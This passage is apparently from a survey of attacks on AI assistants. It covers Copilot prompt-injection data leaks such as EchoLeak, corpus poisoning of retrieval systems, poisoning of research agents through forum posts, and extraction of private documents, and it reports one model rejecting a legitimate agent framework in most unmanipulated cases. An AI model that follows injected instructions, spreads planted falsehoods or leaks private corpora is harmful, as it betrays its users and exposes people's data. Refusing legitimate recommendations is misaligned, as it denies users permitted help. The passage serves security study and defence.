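Microsoft explained the reasoning behind such repairs in a July 2025 account of its defences, though it did not name EchoLeak. It calls indirect prompt injection an inherent risk of current language models. Microsoft still tries to prevent and detect these attacks, for example with Spotlighting, a technique that marks or encodes external text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. But it assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to design its products so that these do no harm.

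### Three conditions for theft

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a system is open to such thefts if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. In EchoLeak these were the employee's files, the outsider's email and the image request. Willison lists 17 cases since April 2023 in products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic.

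The list is relevant to a dispute over how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short commentary with the same title as Ravia's article, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia claims less than his title suggests. He accepts that earlier attacks had stolen data, but says they either needed the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious source or tightly limited what the attacker could take. So EchoLeak removed practical obstacles from a type of attack that was already well known.

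Removing any one of Willison's three conditions stops the theft, but users lose something each time.

Microsoft lets customers limit the private data that Copilot uses by putting sensitivity labels on files and stopping Copilot from summarising files with certain labels. A hidden instruction then cannot extract the contents of those files. But employees can't ask Copilot about them either, and looking things up in private files is the main reason to buy the product. Labels also protect only the files that someone has labelled, so a thief could still take data from the rest.

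Keeping out untrusted content would have stopped EchoLeak at the first step. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot use internal sources by default, include outside messages only when the user asks for them, and never mix the two in one answer. An employee could then ask about a client's email or the company's price list, but not whether the client's offer covers the company's costs. The boundary is also hard to maintain, because employees save outsiders' documents in shared folders. Separating the sources would not have stopped SearchLeak, because its instructions never entered the corpus.

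Blocking the routes by which data can leave is usually the fix that disrupts users least. Copilot could stop showing external images, turn outside links into plain text, or ask for permission before it contacts another server. Similarly, Copilot in Outlook can already draft an email, but the user has to send it. Willison reports that vendors have mostly chosen to block these routes.

It is hard to find every route by which data can leave, because any web request can carry data, including a request to load a picture, and an approved service may pass it on. Blocking every route would prevent data theft by this method, but a planted email could still make Copilot give an employee the attacker's bank details instead of a supplier's. Authorised users could also still extract documents by asking questions.

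### How long the flaws stayed open

None of the finders says when its flaw first appeared in the product, so the exposure windows below are upper limits.

| Flaw | Longest possible window | Part of it after the report to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | 18 to 19 months | About 4 months |
| Reprompt | 25 months | 4.5 months |
| SearchLeak | 31 months | Report date not published |
| CoSnitch | 32.5 months | About 8 months |

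The windows for the consumer version start at its general release, and counting from the public preview would add about ten months to each. CoSnitch could steal data from connected services such as Gmail, but that part of the flaw was open for less time if Microsoft added those connections later. The figure for SearchLeak may also be too high, because Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time it published its notice on 4 June 2026, and the search function may be newer than the rest of the product.

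For the three flaws with a known report date, Microsoft's repair accounted for between a sixth and a quarter of the longest time each flaw could have been open to attack. If the flaws existed from the start, EchoLeak went undiscovered for at least 14 months, as far as anyone knows, and the two consumer flaws for about two years. Faster repairs would have helped, but earlier discovery could have reduced the exposure much more.

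### A foreseeable risk with no known victims

Microsoft had good reason to expect leaks of this kind. Greshake and colleagues had described indirect prompt injection before the release, and Willison's list shows that researchers had used such attacks to extract data from ChatGPT in April 2023 and from its plugins in May. The safeguards that Aim Labs defeated are evidence that Microsoft had considered the danger by January 2025.

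Several of the gaps were also ordinary software faults. Before release, a tester could have tried the link filter with every format that Copilot's display accepts, and checked whether any approved address would fetch a page for an outsider. Neither test requires new knowledge about language models. Varonis makes a similar point about SearchLeak, which combined instructions in a link with two familiar kinds of web flaw. In one, a filter made dangerous content harmless only after the answer was complete, when the browser had already acted on it. In the other, an approved Microsoft service fetched an outside address, a type of flaw known for more than a decade.

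The early access programme was unlikely to find such faults, however many people took part, because the participants were customers trying to get their work done and EchoLeak required a hostile email. Ordinary users have no reason to attempt attacks, so Google's argument that nothing replaces millions of users is weak for this kind of fault.

There are no known victims. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. The GCVE entry shows that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded its exploitation as "none" three days after disclosure. Microsoft marked SearchLeak as not exploited in its notice, and Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone used CoSnitch.

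Outsiders can't easily check these statements. Victims would have noticed little, and in EchoLeak and SearchLeak a Microsoft service made the final request to the attacker's server, so a customer's security team would have seen traffic to a trusted address. Microsoft was better placed to look for attacks because it ran the services that relayed the data, but none of these notices or articles explains what records it searched or how far back they went.

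The repair also limited the harm because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, where one change protected every customer at once. When software runs on customers' own machines, a flaw remains on each machine that has not been updated, and attackers may already have learned of it from its publication. Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak only after the repair, when the information was of little use for attacking Copilot.

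But central control also meant that every customer had the flaw at the same time. Ravia believes no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. For about four months Microsoft knew of the flaw and its customers did not, so a company with especially sensitive files could not decide whether to switch Copilot off while Microsoft prepared the repair. Disclosing the flaw earlier would have given customers that choice, but also shown attackers what to look for.

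A server-side repair also can't recover data that was already stolen. In one part of CoSnitch, a web page could write an instruction into Copilot's long-term memory, where it affected later conversations until the user deleted it. Changing a password did not remove the instruction, and blocking new ones does not by itself delete those already stored.

### Why similar leaks came back

In July 2025 Microsoft wrote that when someone reports a flaw, it looks for variants and tries to protect against the general class. SearchLeak shows that this work was incomplete. Like EchoLeak, it used an automatically loaded image and an approved Microsoft service that would fetch an outside page. The two attacks used different services, but the same check would have identified both.

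Several of the attacks also started the same way, with instructions in a link. In one of them, Reprompt, Copilot's safeguard against leaks covered only its first web request. Varonis stated in January 2026 that the flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. This was true of the complete attack, but Varonis later wrote that it was surprised to find that instructions in a link also worked in the enterprise search function. CoSnitch also started with instructions in a link. Varonis found this opening by asking Copilot why such an attack was impossible, because the answers described an undocumented feature that made it possible.

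Four flaws do not prove that Copilot has become less safe. Varonis, which sells data-security products and benefits from the attention, found three of them, so the count partly reflects how hard one firm was looking. New functions also create new ways to attack Copilot and give attackers more to steal, such as the contents of a connected Gmail account. Still, closer scrutiny alone doesn't easily explain the similarities, since Microsoft had already seen the same types of fault in its own products.

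Prompt injection as a whole may never be curable, as David C argues, but some narrower classes of it are. Microsoft could remove many possible flaws either by restricting every approved service that fetches outside pages on request, or by making all its assistants wait for the user to press a key before they run a prompt that arrived in a link.

Ravia makes a similar argument by comparison with buffer overflows. Once engineers had identified stack overflows as a specific kind, they could build a protection that stops most attacks that use them. He proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use private data without the user's consent. Under his rule, an email from outside the organisation should not be able to draw on data from inside it. If the rule kept outside emails and internal files apart, users would lose answers that combine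 the two. His firm developed a protective product based on the idea, so he has a commercial interest in the category.

Microsoft has since worked on known weak points in the existing defences. Ravia had complained that classifiers lack realistic training examples, and Microsoft has released more than 370,000 prompts from a public contest in which over 800 people attacked defences against prompt injection. In July 2026 it also began to screen incoming email for text aimed at AI assistants and to quarantine high-confidence detections automatically, according to a notice from Microsoft (2026). The screening is on by default but only for customers with certain subscriptions, whereas the EchoLeak fix reached everyone. The screening also cannot catch a malicious link that arrives through another company's chat service.

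A research system called FIDES instead uses information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks movements that break a rule, such as confidential text going into an outside web address. This protection does not depend on recognising the wording of an attack, so phrasing a malicious email politely does not help the attacker. In July 2025 Microsoft listed FIDES among the research projects behind its next generation of defences.

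## PoisonedRAG: five planted passages among millions

EchoLeak worked through one planted email in one employee's mailbox. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that a few false passages can also manipulate a system that searches a corpus of millions. The researchers planted five passages for each question they targeted, in corpora of up to 8.8 million passages. In most of their tests, the system gave their chosen false answer more than 90% of the time.

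Zou and colleagues posted the first version of *PoisonedRAG* online in February 2024, three months before Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, and published the final version at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. They attacked only their own test systems, so no users were at risk. Their results show what corpus poisoning can do under the conditions they set, and later papers disagree about how often those conditions hold in practice.

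### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker picks a question and a false answer. In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, the question is who runs OpenAI and the false answer is Apple's Tim Cook. The attacker can add a few passages to the corpus but cannot read the rest of it, and cannot inspect or query the generator.

PoisonedRAG tests attackers with two levels of knowledge about the retriever. In the black-box setting, the attacker cannot inspect or query the retriever. In the white-box setting, the attacker has a copy of it and can use that copy to make a planted passage match the question more closely. The white-box setting is realistic for products that use a published retriever, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default.

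In both settings the attacker needs write access. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and they note that an insider could add files to a company's private corpus. They assumed this access in their experiments and did not edit any live pages.

As in any corpus poisoning, a planted passage has to be retrieved and then determine the answer. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. A passage meets the generation condition if it leads the generator to the attacker's chosen answer when it is the only passage in the prompt. Zou and colleagues reason that such a passage is also more likely to work when the prompt contains other passages too.

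The paper's comparisons with other attacks show that neither condition is enough alone. On one dataset, an attack using passages that matched the question but made no false claim succeeded 3% of the time, even though the retriever always selected them. Another attack, aimed only at the generator, succeeded 2% of the time, and the retriever never selected its passages.

Plain false text, with nothing added to help the retriever find it, did much better. On the same dataset, it filled about half the places in the prompt and succeeded 69% of the time. On a second dataset, the retriever selected nearly all of it and the attack succeeded every time. So for some questions, ordinary misinformation on the right subject works without technical refinement.

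### Results on three datasets

Zou and colleagues used three public question-answering datasets, each with its own corpus. The corpora of Natural Questions and HotpotQA come from Wikipedia, and that of MS-MARCO comes from web pages. They attacked 100 questions from each dataset, all with short factual answers, and had GPT-4 invent the false answers. The retriever selected five passages per question, the same number that the attacker planted. These are the results with Google's PaLM 2 as the generator:

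| Dataset | Passages in corpus | Correct answers without attack | Black-box success | White-box success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 90% |

Across the eight models Zou and colleagues tested, the attack success rate ranged from 74% to 99%. Knowing the retriever helped the attacker in most cases but not all. The researchers suspect that adjusting a passage to suit the retriever sometimes blurs its meaning, which makes the generator less likely to give the attacker's answer. Keeping the retriever secret gives an operator little protection.

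The paper counts an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the output, even if the output mentions it only to reject it. When the researchers checked the answers by hand, the black-box success rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%, while the rate for PaLM 2 rose by one point. The automatic count therefore overstates some results, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

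The attack also has little effect on other questions. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions they had not targeted. In the black-box setting, planted passages reached the prompt for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. A company that monitors the general quality of its assistant's answers would probably not notice the attack.

### Why a larger corpus hardly helps

Suppose a corpus has 2.7 million passages, *k* is 5, and someone asks when a certain bridge opened. Nearly all the passages are about other subjects and score below 0.30. The five best genuine passages score 0.82, 0.78, 0.71, 0.66 and 0.60, but only the top two give the opening date. The other three describe the bridge's design and traffic.

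An attacker's passage needs to beat 0.60 to enter the prompt. If every planted passage scores above 0.82, the prompt changes as follows:

| Planted passages | Genuine passages left in the prompt | Of these, passages with the correct date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The five planted passages make up about 0.0002% of this corpus but all of the text the generator receives. Adding another 18 million passages about other subjects would make no difference, because they would also score below 0.30, leaving the fifth-best genuine score at 0.60. Zou and colleagues confirmed this with a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, nearly eight times the size of the Natural Questions corpus. Black-box success on the same questions was 95%, compared with 97% on the smaller corpus.

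By contrast, if ten new passages about the bridge's opening gave the correct date and scored above 0.90, they would compete directly with the planted ones.

### Four defences that fell short

Zou and colleagues first tried rewording the question before the search, so that a passage written to match the original wording might no longer match. The black-box attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.

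PoisonedRAG also tested filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Garbled text has high perplexity, but the planted passages read like normal prose. A filter strict enough to catch most of them would also have removed a large share of the genuine passages. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because each planted passage was worded differently.

The fourth defence was to retrieve more passages. With *k* at 50, five planted passages make up at most a tenth of the prompt, but the black-box attack succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. In the bridge example, most of the 45 genuine passages would contain nothing about the opening date, so they could not contradict the false one. Longer prompts also cost more to process.

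Black-box attacks also succeeded between 73% and 87% of the time against two more elaborate RAG designs, Self-RAG and CRAG. Both assess whether retrieved material is useful before relying on it, but planted passages are highly relevant to the question. Voting defences such as RobustRAG aim to limit how far any one passage can sway the answer, which none of these measures does.

### CorruptRAG: one passage instead of five

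The bridge example has one planted passage and two correct ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that PoisonedRAG works only when its passages outnumber the correct ones in the prompt. Planting enough of them takes effort and gives a defender more to detect. They examined 50 questions from Natural Questions, and most had fewer than three correct passages among the top five retrieved.

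Their own attack, CorruptRAG, plants one passage per question, written mainly to override correct passages in the same prompt. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand. When they limited every attack to one passage, the two variants of CorruptRAG succeeded between 84% and 98% of the time across three datasets and four OpenAI models, compared with between 52% and 83% for black-box PoisonedRAG.

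A single PoisonedRAG passage succeeded more than half the time, which weakens the claim about majorities, since one passage can outnumber the correct ones only if there are none. Some of the attacked questions may have had no correct passage in the top five, but confirming that this explains the result would require separate success rates for questions with no correct passages, one, and two or more. Zou and colleagues did find that success rises with the number of planted passages in the prompt, so a majority helps even if it is not always necessary.

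CorruptRAG also got past defences that had worked against other attacks. A detector based on a language model caught 95% of passages containing injected instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's, which contain no commands. Another defence, a stronger form of one that retrieves more passages, was meant to bring in more correct material. It cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG still succeeded about 80% of the time.

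### A corpus with many correct passages

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with CorruptRAG's, ran 13 attacks on five datasets in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They then made a medium and a large expansion of each corpus by adding passages that supported the correct answers, and ran the attacks again.

The table gives their results on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini as the generator. The number of places is how many of the five passages in the prompt were planted by the attacker, on average, calculated from the paper's retrieval scores.

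| Attack | Original corpus | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box: success | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box: places | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| CorruptRAG, stronger variant: success | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG, stronger variant: places | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The added passages helped by displacing some of the planted ones and contradicting those that remained. In the medium expansion, PoisonedRAG's passages still made up almost half of those retrieved, but the attack succeeded on only 11% of questions. CorruptRAG succeeded on 50% with a slightly smaller share, so each of its passages had more influence on the generator.

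This helps with questions that many independent sources answer. It helps much less with a company's leave policy or a supplier's bank details, which may appear in only one file, and not at all with a data void like the one the BBC's Thomas Germain filled with his hot-dog ranking. The benchmark's added passages were also close in meaning to the questions under attack, but a real operator does not know which questions an attacker will choose. The protection varied by dataset, and on MS-MARCO the stronger CorruptRAG variant still succeeded 44% of the time after the large expansion.

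Even on the original corpus, PoisonedRAG's 62% success rate is well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported. Zhang, Xin and colleagues had to use a different generator because PaLM 2 is no longer available, and they think this probably explains the gap. Black-box PoisonedRAG also succeeded against all ten models from 2024 and 2025 that they tested on Natural Questions, at rates from 54% for GPT-4o to 76% for a Gemini model.

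However, small differences between papers mean little. The CorruptRAG paper reports 69% for PoisonedRAG with one passage, while the benchmark reports 62% with five passages on the same dataset and generator. The two teams used different questions and similarity scores.

One of the seven defences in the benchmark, TrustRAG, did well. It combines filtering with other changes to the system, and it cut black-box PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions from 62% to 5% and raised the share of correct answers from 27% to 68%. The attacks predated the test and nobody had tailored them to TrustRAG, so an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, might do better. For that reason, the benchmark's conclusion that current defences fail to provide robust protection may be less harsh than it looks beside TrustRAG's result.

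### Confundo: split documents and reworded questions

Zou and colleagues planted their texts in the corpus as complete passages, but an attacker who plants a whole document does not know where the software will split it. A split can separate the words that match the question from the false answer, and the retriever may then select only the fragment without the false answer.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, found that this routine step makes earlier attacks much less effective. They built a RAG system with 128-token passages and gave the generator the best three, settings chosen for the most accurate answers rather than for security. On questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama 3 8B as the generator, the best of four earlier attacks succeeded 54% of the time. PoisonedRAG, another of the four, succeeded less often.

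Hu and colleagues then designed Confundo, an attack meant to survive such splitting. It succeeded 88% of the time with one planted text per question, even though the attacker had no access to the target system and did not know its settings. The success rate stayed between 86% and 92% when the researchers used other generators, including Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Users rarely phrase a question exactly as an attacker expects. Rewording the questions reduced Confundo's success rate by about 7 percentage points, while earlier attacks lost up to half their effect. Zou and colleagues had found a much smaller loss from rewording, but they had planted five complete passages for each question.

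Confundo can also change the opinions expressed in a system's answers, which PoisonedRAG's short factual questions do not test. Without an attack, 6% of one system's answers to controversial questions were negative in tone. Confundo raised the share to 60%, while two earlier attacks designed for this purpose reached 10% at most. Such an answer may contain no false statement for a fact-checker to catch.

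### What a test with only PoisonedRAG would get wrong

A team that runs PoisonedRAG against its assistant before release and gets a low success rate might conclude that the system resists corpus poisoning, even if the attack failed only because the document splitter happened to break up the planted texts. Hu and colleagues warn of this false sense of security. Confundo was designed to overcome the splitting obstacle.

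A team can make the same mistake when choosing a defence. In the CorruptRAG experiments, retrieving more correct material cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG still succeeded about 80% of the time. A team that tested this defence only against PoisonedRAG could overestimate how well it protects the system.

A team can also overestimate the risk. In the benchmark, the attack succeeded only 3% of the time on questions for which the corpus had plenty of correct material. But a team that copies the original experiment and gets a 97% success rate may decide that anyone who can plant five passages can control any answer, and might then spend money protecting answers that are already fairly safe.

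A more informative test would run whole documents through the team's own splitter, reword the questions and use several attacks. It would also report results separately for questions that only one genuine passage answers, because an average over all questions could hide the ones most at risk.

### Agents that search the web

All these experiments let the attacker write to the corpus. On the open web, the search engine may never return an attacker's page. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies a way around this. Deep-research agents run many web searches for one question and write a report with citations. On some topics, they keep finding the same Reddit threads and other pages that the public can add to. An attacker can add text to one of those pages instead of trying to get a new page into the search results.

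The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents running GPT-4o-mini. Pages written by users made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved. To simulate an attack without changing any live page, they intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the summary of one frequently retrieved page, recommending an invented product or service.

An attack succeeds only if the search returns the altered page and the agent then mentions the invented name, so

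$$\Pr(\text{mention}) = \Pr(\text{page returned}) \times \Pr(\text{mention} \mid \text{page returned})$$

| Agent | Altered page returned | Name mentioned, if page returned | Name mentioned, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range 38–51% as a share of generated reports, but that range counts only reports for which the search returned the page. The share of all reports is 22–37%, which is still high for 13 words on one page. In a separate test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads. The added words made up less than 4% of the text the agents retrieved, and the invented name appeared in 18–31% of reports.

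Some features of the design favoured the attacker. The researchers chose topics on which people often consult forums, picked the pages based on what each agent had already retrieved, and did not test whether moderators would have deleted the added text. Results also varied widely by topic. When the agents retrieved the page, two of them mentioned an invented roadside-assistance firm in at least two-thirds of their reports, but none mentioned an invented cryptocurrency in more than 30%.

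Moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements have acknowledged that people already attempt such manipulation. The researchers therefore ran 460 questions about supplements through one of the agents, and 46 of the reports (10%) mentioned a compound that does not exist. They did not attack any commercial agent, because that would have meant planting falsehoods on the real web, but they did count commercial agents' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but only 0.4% in OpenAI's.

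Blocking user-written pages stops this attack. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov say that blocking them also makes reports worse, but the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score doesn't capture the value of first-hand experience, which is plausible but untested. Perplexity filtering was counterproductive here because the planted text read more smoothly than genuine forum posts, so the filter would have removed the genuine posts first.

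The other simulation starts after the search engine has returned the attacker's pages. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent recommends the product those pages promote. They replaced one or three of the top ten search results for questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and tested 13 models on 308 cases each.

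Attack success rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. These rates don't account for the difficulty of getting pages into the top results, so real attacks would succeed less often. The rates can still be compared across models because every model was given the same manipulated pages.

The kind of manipulation mattered as much as the model. Hidden instructions to the agent worked in 0.3% of cases on average. Three seemingly independent pages that agreed with one another worked in 24.8%, and the rate was 37.2% when the three pages also cited one another and claimed institutional authority. Adding more distinct sources raised the success rate, but repeating the same source did not. A commercial network like the one Tang and colleagues mapped, with thousands of seemingly unrelated accounts, could create that appearance of independent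 agreement.

Models that resist manipulation can also reject legitimate recommendations. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked models about add-ons for AI agents, where accepting a recommendation means installing software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a legitimate agent framework, in eight of ten cases that contained no manipulation. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases when several fake sources agreed. GPT-5.4-mini had been almost immune in the main test, so its score there would have been a poor guide to how safely it recommends software.

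## Private document stores: what can be extracted by asking questions

An attacker may be able to copy a private corpus just by asking questions and collecting the answers, which any user of an assistant can do. The attacker doesn't have to get documents into the corpus, as in poisoning, or plant an email, as the outsider did in EchoLeak. Private data can also leak without an attacker. Arzanipour and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that answers a question about the side effects of radiation therapy and includes details that identify a patient.

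### Queries in two parts

*The Good and The Bad* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this kind of extraction. Each query combined text that determined which passages the retriever selected with a request that the generator reproduce them. The request was needed because the generator would normally use the passages to write an answer rather than copy them out.

The team built test systems on 500,000 emails from employees of the company Enron and 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The retriever selected two passages per query. In the untargeted attack, the steering text came from random web pages, so the attacker needed no knowledge of the corpus. In the targeted attack, it resembled the words that usually come before a phone number or email address, or it named a disease. These are the results of 250 queries per test, with GPT-3.5 as the generator:

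| Corpus | Attack | Different passages retrieved | Different excerpts copied word for word | Targeted items recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | Untargeted | 452 | 122 | Not applicable |
| Emails | Targeted | 322 | 106 | 205 personal details |
| Medical conversations | Untargeted | 331 | 106 | Not applicable |
| Medical conversations | Targeted | 445 | 195 | 148 conversations |

The 122 excerpts from the untargeted attack on the emails make up about 0.02% of that corpus. The danger at this stage was that a stranger could obtain some private records with little effort, though attackers were still far from being able to copy a whole corpus.

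### Less leakage from training data

A language model can also leak text that it memorised in training. Zeng and colleagues tested whether retrieval changes this, using GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model whose training data included the Enron emails. They sent it 5,000 queries designed to extract personal details, first without retrieval and then with three corpora.

| Corpus | Email addresses leaked from training data | Phone numbers leaked from training data | Phone numbers leaked from the corpus |
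|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 27 | Not applicable |
| Medical conversations | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wikipedia text | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Emails from another organisation | 4 | 17 | 65 |

In a separate test, the researchers gave the model the openings of 1,000 training texts. It closely reproduced the continuations of 213 texts without retrieval and 33 to 70 with it. The researchers suggest that a model relies less on its memory when it has retrieved passages to draw on.

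The benefit depends on what those passages contain. The system leaked 82 phone numbers in total when its corpus was the other organisation's emails, three times as many as the model had leaked on its own. Adding a public corpus probably reduces the risk to personal data, but adding a private one may increase it. The experiment used one small model, so the size of the effect could differ in current models.

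### The files behind custom GPTs

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, tested 25 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular purpose, often with their own uploaded files. The researchers selected them at random from OpenAI's store, in fields that included law, finance and medicine. Simple requests to copy text failed, but a more elaborate request made all 25 leak text from their files. It worked on the first query for 17 and on the second for the other eight, and queries yielded about 750 words on average.

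The team then tried to reconstruct two whole collections, using 100 queries for each. They recovered 41.73% of a 77,000-word Harry Potter novel (about 32,000 words) and 3.22% of a 1,569,000-word set of new Wikipedia articles (about 51,000 words). A large corpus takes longer to steal in full, but its size doesn't reduce the amount of text each query extracts. The model may have memorised parts of the novel in training, which would have made them easier to reproduce.

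This type of leak was already publicly known. In 2023, other researchers had used ChatGPT's tool for running code to obtain files uploaded to custom GPTs. Qi, Zhang and colleagues thought immediate malicious use was unlikely because most RAG systems at the time drew on public sources. Their results date from March 2024 and may not apply to the product today.

In experiments, better models leaked at least as much as weaker ones. The largest of three Llama 2 models copied retrieved passages most faithfully, and training models to follow instructions made them much more likely to copy text on request.

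### Extraction without suspicious requests

A filter can look for requests to repeat text, or compare the answer with the retrieved passages and block long matches. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called IKEA, designed to avoid both checks. It asks questions that an ordinary user might ask and collects the facts in the answers.

The attacker needs to know only the general subject of the corpus, such as genetic disorders. Software generates related concepts and turns one of them into a question. If the system refuses or has nothing relevant, the software becomes less likely to choose similar concepts. If the answer is useful, the software asks about a neighbouring concept, close enough to stay within the corpus but different enough to bring up new material. When the answers become repetitive, it starts again from a different concept.

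The motive for extracting documents may be commercial. Wang and colleagues cite costs of $5.1 million to $120 million for building three large knowledge bases. Someone who extracts enough of such a collection can build a competing assistant without paying to compile it.

### Mapping a corpus step by step

*Pirates of the RAG* (2024) had already automated extraction with a freely available language model, aiming to cover as much of the hidden corpus as possible. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RAGCrawler, a program that records the people, things and relationships mentioned in each answer as a network and uses gaps in the network to choose the next question. If a company's support assistant has described three faults but the repairs for only two, the program asks how to repair the third.

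They measured coverage, the share of the corpus that reached the generator at least once. After *B* questions, *q₁* to *q_B*, to a corpus 𝒟 of *N* documents, it is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{t=1}^{B} R(q_t, \mathcal{D})\right|}{N}$$

where *R* is again the retriever's selection. The union counts a document once, however often it comes up.

With 1,000 questions, RAGCrawler covered 66.8% of the corpus on average across four corpora and four generators. IKEA covered 46.1%, and an earlier attack that relied on explicit requests covered 9.6%. RAGCrawler needed between 568 questions (for a set of medical conversations) and 4,040 (for research papers on COVID-19) to reach 70% coverage. A detector that judged the intent of each question flagged only 1.07% of RAGCrawler's questions, because each was harmless on its own.

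These figures come from samples of 1,000 documents, with the retriever selecting ten per question. The full COVID-19 collection has about 171,000 documents, so covering 70% of it would take at least 12,000 questions even if the retriever never selected the same document twice. The real number would be much higher. Limiting how many questions each account can ask would slow the attack, but an attacker could open more accounts.

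Coverage also overstates what the attacker obtains, since an answer based on ten documents may reveal only a sentence from some of them. Yao and colleagues therefore built substitute assistants from the stolen answers. These answered between 38% and 53% of the test questions and refused the rest, so they were poor replacements for the originals, but an attacker looking for personal data doesn't need a working replacement.

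### What the percentages measure

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compares six attacks and four defences under the same conditions. Xu and colleagues call this benchmark KE-Bench. Its retrieval score is the number of distinct passages retrieved divided by the total number retrieved, counting repeats.

Suppose an attacker asks 100 questions, each retrieving ten passages, and the 1,000 results include 400 distinct passages. The KE-Bench score is 40% whatever the size of the corpus. Coverage, the share of the corpus retrieved, is 40% if the corpus has 1,000 passages but 0.4% if it has 100,000. A high KE-Bench score means that the attacker's questions retrieved few repeats, but it does not show how much of the corpus was exposed.

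The table gives the scores of three attacks, averaged over four corpora. The defence is a similarity threshold, which discards passages that match the question poorly even if they are among the best *k*.

| Attack | How it chooses questions | Score without defence | Score with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA | Searches for text whose embedding is far from passages already found | 60.9% | 24.0% |
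| CopyBreak | Alternates between new subjects and text next to passages already found | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | Asks ordinary questions about related concepts | 24.5% | 31.3% |

The DGEA attack scores highest when there is no defence, but its unnatural queries match the corpus poorly, so a similarity threshold removes much of what they retrieve. DGEA also works well only if the attacker has the same embedding model as the target. IKEA's questions match the corpus closely. Its score may have risen with the threshold because the threshold removed repeated passages from the total.

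A filter that rejected suspicious questions blocked most attacks but not the IKEA attack. IKEA obtains paraphrases and almost none of the original wording, which limits its use for pirating a novel. But a paraphrased diagnosis reveals just as much about a patient as the original. Qi, Sahu and colleagues conclude that no single defence protects completely.

### When presence reveals a diagnosis

Membership inference can reveal a secret even if the attacker learns nothing new from the document. Suppose an HIV clinic runs an assistant over its patients' records, and an employer has a copy of a job applicant's medical summary. The summary describes a knee operation and does not mention HIV. If the employer can tell from the assistant's answers that the summary is in the clinic's corpus, it can infer that the applicant is a patient there.

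One method Tran and colleagues describe is to remove words from the document and see whether the system can supply them. The employer might blank out the date of the operation and the type of implant. A correct answer is weak evidence if any well-informed system could have guessed it, so a later method compares the answers with those of a reference system. Suppose the clinic's assistant fills eight of ten gaps. If the reference fills seven, the employer has learned little, but if it fills only two, the summary is probably in the corpus.

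Success rates for such attacks can mislead when half the documents in a test come from the corpus. Suppose a method is right 90% of the time, both for patients and for everyone else, and an employer checks 10,000 people, of whom 100 are patients. The method flags 90 patients and 990 others, so only 8% of the people it flags are patients. The employer may also reject the other 92%, mistaking them for patients.

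Xu and colleagues describe a legitimate use for the same technique, which is checking whether a company has put someone's personal data into its corpus.

### Turning embeddings back into text

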